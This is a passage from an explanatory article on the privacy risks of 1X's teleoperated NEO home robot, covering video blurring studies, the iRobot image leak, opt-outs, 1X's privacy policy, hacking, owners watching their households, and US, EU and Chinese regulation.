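So blurring can hide a face, but it is unlikely to hide that someone is in the room or roughly what they are doing. An operator who visits every week might also recognize people by their height or voice, since BGR reports that operators also hear through NEO. Blurring is probably still the right choice for this robot. Removing people from the picture altogether would be dangerous, because the operator of a 66-pound machine needs to notice a toddler. But NEO has a harder task than the researchers did, because it has to find and blur every person in live video, while they edited their clips after filming.

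Hubers and colleagues also tested whether hiding private things makes an operator's job harder. Thirty people drove a robot through an unfamiliar apartment and listed the cleaning supplies they saw. For half of them, the researchers hid signs that children visited, altering the apartment itself to imitate perfect video filters. They removed the toys and a stroller, hung a black sheet over the bedroom door and replaced the family photos with blurred copies.

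Both groups found a little over five of the six supplies on average. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement that children regularly visited was 3.86 for the unaltered apartment and 2.13 for the altered one.

This is encouraging for no-go zones, because the black sheet had the same effect as a zone that also blocked the view. But the participants only had to look around, whereas an operator folding laundry has to see the clothes. If these include children's pyjamas, no filter can hide that a child lives there.

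Many people would dislike having a stranger operate a robot in their home, even with good filters. Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues (2017), in *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot*, showed people animated videos of a robot in a home and varied the description of the person controlling it. In the first of four studies, 64 people watched the robot open a fridge. They were less comfortable if the operator was a home appraiser they had never met than if it was their sister, and they felt more strongly that they should be at home. That preference conflicts with 1X's advertising of coming back to a cleaner home, since the robot would be working while the owner is out.

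In the last study, 65 people imagined someone touring their home by robot before a party. They worried much more when that person was a stranger than a close friend. Forty-five of them ranked a video of the robot looking into a desk drawer as the most concerning, and 14 chose one of it looking around a messy bedroom. Only two were most concerned about the robot making eye contact.

Putting away laundry is one of the most useful chores for NEO, but also one of the most intrusive, because it involves bedrooms and drawers. 1X could probably ease some of the discomfort by introducing operators by name and assigning each customer the same one every time. However, the studies only measured reactions to imaginary situations, and a customer who likes the operator still has to worry about the recording.

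### Recordings and the opt-out

1X keeps recordings of sessions for training. It doesn't appear to have said whether it blurs people in the stored copy, how long it keeps the footage or who else can watch it.

Images that iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, collected in homes have already leaked. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that iRobot sent images from the homes of testers and employees to companies whose workers labelled the objects in them, to train the vacuum's software to recognize furniture and other obstacles. Gig workers in Venezuela on a 2020 project shared at least 15 of these images in social media groups, including one of a minor and one of a woman on the toilet.

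iRobot's supplier had given the workers the images, so they didn't need to hack anything. iRobot had promised testers that it would vet its suppliers and hold them to strict confidentiality. The listing that describes 1X's operators also mentions confidentiality agreements, but such agreements aren't enough. One tester, who works in IT, thought iRobot had disclosed the data collection responsibly and objected mainly that a contractor had been able to export the images. 1X could prevent such exports by letting staff view footage only on systems that block copying.

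iRobot's chief executive replied that the company needed such images to make its robots smarter, and that they came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. Nearly a dozen participants nevertheless told the magazine that they felt misled. The agreements it reviewed mentioned machine learning, but never explicitly that other people would look at the pictures.

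1X has been much more open about this, since its description of Expert Mode is about a person who sees through the robot. But it has described only the people who operate NEO, not anyone who might label the recordings later. If 1X gives the labeling to outside companies without saying so, its customers will be in much the same position as iRobot's testers.

Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer who used to head the internet and technology bureau at the New York Attorney General's office, makes the critics' best case. She told TechRadar that companies like 1X collect everything from where people keep their dish soap to live video of their children. She argued that companies should protect such sensitive data with strong security, anonymise it and keep it only as long as necessary. She also warned that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, the training is "virtually impossible to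 completely unwind". If 1X deletes a recording after training on it, the model's parameters still reflect that recording, and the only sure way to undo this is to train the model again without it.

Stored footage is probably a greater threat to privacy than the models trained on it. A leaked video can reveal what was in a family's laundry basket, which usually can't be recovered from a model that learned folding from that footage. The risk from training may be higher with the 1X World Model, because it generates video and could conceivably reproduce part of a scene it was trained on.

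1X replies in its FAQ that it doesn't use the data to build customer profiles, doesn't sell it and lets customers opt out. This is a good answer to people who fear that 1X will use footage of their kitchen to make money from advertisers, but it doesn't address McGee's concerns about security and deletion.

The opt-out applies to training, but it isn't clear whether it also stops recording. BGR describes it as covering "certain data collection and sharing practices", which could mean that 1X doesn't record the session, or that it records the session but leaves it out of the training data. Only the first would protect the customer from a leak. In either case, the operator still watches live. It is safer to opt out before the first session, because data is hard to remove from a trained model.

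Børnich's "social contract" leaves it unclear whether customers can really refuse. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said 1X would ask people who preordered to let operators look into their homes to collect training data. Perhaps early customers have to accept operators but can keep their recordings out of training, which would be fair. But if customers who opt out also lose Expert Mode, their robot will be able to do few chores, and most people won't consider that a genuine choice. 1X should settle this before asking anyone to pay $19,800.

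The company also needs to know how many people would opt out. TechRadar asked its nearly half a million WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot "learning skills based on your in-home data", and 870 answered:

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, but a housekeeping robot would be awesome | 409 | 47% |
| Awful and a total breach of privacy | 340 | 39% |
| What they had always dreamed of | 73 | 8% |
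| Happy to let NEO train in their home | 48 | 6% |

The poll proves little. Fewer than one in 500 followers answered, and those with strong feelings were probably the most likely to. The options also overlap, since someone who had always dreamed of such a robot might be happy to share data too. And the followers weren't necessarily people who would consider spending $20,000 on a robot. In practice, many owners may share data because they never change the setting.

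### The privacy policy

A customer would normally look for the missing details in 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which the company last updated on 27 October 2025, the day before the launch. The policy covers how 1X handles contact details, payment information and data about website use, but it doesn't mention NEO or any video or sound from a robot.

1X also writes there that it does not knowingly collect personal information from children, which is plausible for a website but impossible for a robot that tidies a home where children live.

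No customer had a NEO at the time of the 2025 policy, so 1X could reasonably leave the robot for a later one. But in early December 2026, with the first deliveries promised by the end of the month, neither such a policy nor the Terms of Sale appears to be public. Agreeing to the 2025 policy can hardly count as agreeing to let NEO film at home.

Some of the policy's terms would be worrying if 1X applied them to NEO's recordings. The company can share personal information with service providers and advertising partners, and it sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps that information. It can also sell or transfer the information in a merger or acquisition, and SoftBank has discussed buying a majority stake in 1X. The company's promise not to sell customers' data is in an FAQ, which a new owner could rewrite.

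Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* is more specific. It lists the performance data the company receives from its four-legged robot Spot, including how many times the robot has fallen. The company receives images and audio only if the customer takes an express action to send them. 1X could likewise list what NEO records and leave sharing off until the customer turns it on. 1X would lose more than Boston Dynamics by leaving sharing off, because it wants the images for training.

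At least one customer seems to have paid before he understood how NEO worked. In InsideEVs' *Man Preorders Tesla Optimus Competitor's Humanoid Robot For A $500/Month Subscription*, a TikTok user called Ray says he put down the $200 deposit and became concerned after The Wall Street Journal's report that someone would be "looking into my house and seeing everything in my house". He overstates what an operator could see if he used the safeguards. 1X had also described Expert Mode on its order page, but a company can't assume that customers have understood something this unusual just because the page mentioned it.

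### Police and hackers

McGee warned that footage customers think of as private could be sought through a subpoena or search warrant. 1X's privacy policy allows it to give personal information to the authorities in response to lawful requests. Stored footage is a more realistic target than the scenario imagined by a Reddit user quoted in TechRadar, in which the police order an operator to search an empty house with NEO. The user conceded that this would be illegal. Deleting recordings quickly would be the best protection, because 1X couldn't then hand them over, but the company also wants to keep them for training.

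Børnich acknowledged that a security breach is always possible. A hacker can only watch through an ordinary camera, but one who took control of NEO could also open the front door, which is one of the few things 1X promised the robot would do from the first day. One person who replied to Ray made this point, calling NEO a security risk, not a privacy concern. The danger would grow if customers connected NEO to other devices, as 1X employees already do with spare heads, according to Koetsier.

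Owner approval and the ear-ring lights help against a hacker only if the hacker can't change the software that controls them. A light wired directly to the cameras or a physical shutter would be harder to defeat, but 1X lists neither in its specifications. NEO could use a shutter only while parked, because it needs its cameras to walk.

There is no public report of anyone hacking a NEO. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025), classed the launch as a possible threat to privacy and noted no actual harm. Customers didn't have the robot yet, so the absence of reported harm is weak reassurance.

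### Owners who watch their own household

1X's safeguards mostly protect the owner from the operator and do little for other people in the home if the owner is the one watching. An owner can monitor NEO in the app and pilot it with a headset from anywhere in the world. The owner can use this to check whether the stove is off, but also to follow a partner from room to room or listen in on a babysitter.

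The owner approves the sessions and sets the no-go zones, so neither safeguard protects the partner. 1X has said that the ear rings change colour when its own operators are in control, but it apparently hasn't said whether they do so for the owner. Making them change for every remote user would be an easy improvement. Since NEO responds to speech, 1X could also let anyone in the room end a remote session by asking.

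People may underestimate the risk from an operator they know. Participants in Rueben and colleagues' studies were much more relaxed about such an operator, but a jealous partner may care far more than a 1X employee about what a particular customer does all day.

In MIT Technology Review, Albert Fox Cahn, director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, made a related objection to iRobot's tests, that the person who signs up has to "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home". 1X's approach has the same weakness, and NEO can follow people to places a vacuum cleaner can't reach.

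### What the law requires

US law leaves much of the protection of customers' privacy to 1X. TechRadar reported that only 20 states had data privacy laws as of April 2025, so a customer's right to see or delete recordings may depend on where they live. Illinois has a strict law on biometric information, such as measurements of a face. It kept Sony from selling its robot dog Aibo there, because the dog could recognize family members. 1X could have the same problem if NEO identifies people by their faces. 1X advertises a memory that lets NEO personalize its behaviour, but doesn't say on the order page whether that memory includes faces.

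The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is stricter and would apply if 1X sold NEO there. McGee advises AI developers to follow the strictest privacy law wherever they operate. For 1X, that would mean building the EU's protections into the first American robots, which is easier than adding them after it has collected thousands of hours of video.

Governments have started to regulate humanoid robots, but mainly for reasons other than privacy in the home. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) describes a measure that the county's supervisors approved unanimously in August. It calls for permits, emergency kill switches and fire precautions for commercial humanoids, and for tracking the jobs they replace. 1X planned its second factory in San Carlos, which is in the county. The reported measures don't deal with cameras in private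 homes.

China proposed rules in December 2026 that would require humanoid robots to remind users regularly that they aren't human and to get consent before initiating physical contact, according to Slashdot's *China Seeks To Regulate Relationships Between Humans and Robots* (2026). The rules are aimed mainly at excessive emotional attachment. The US government has extended its restrictions on Chinese-made goods to robot vacuums and lawnmowers. Writing under Techdirt's *robots* tag, Karl Bode argues that the government should instead open the market and fund regulators who police privacy violations and other abuses by every company. Restrictions based on a robot's origin wouldn't affect what 1X does with footage from a NEO made in California.

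The US appears to have no rule specifically for remote operators in home robots. Beyond general privacy laws, buyers will have to rely on 1X's promises in the Terms of Sale.
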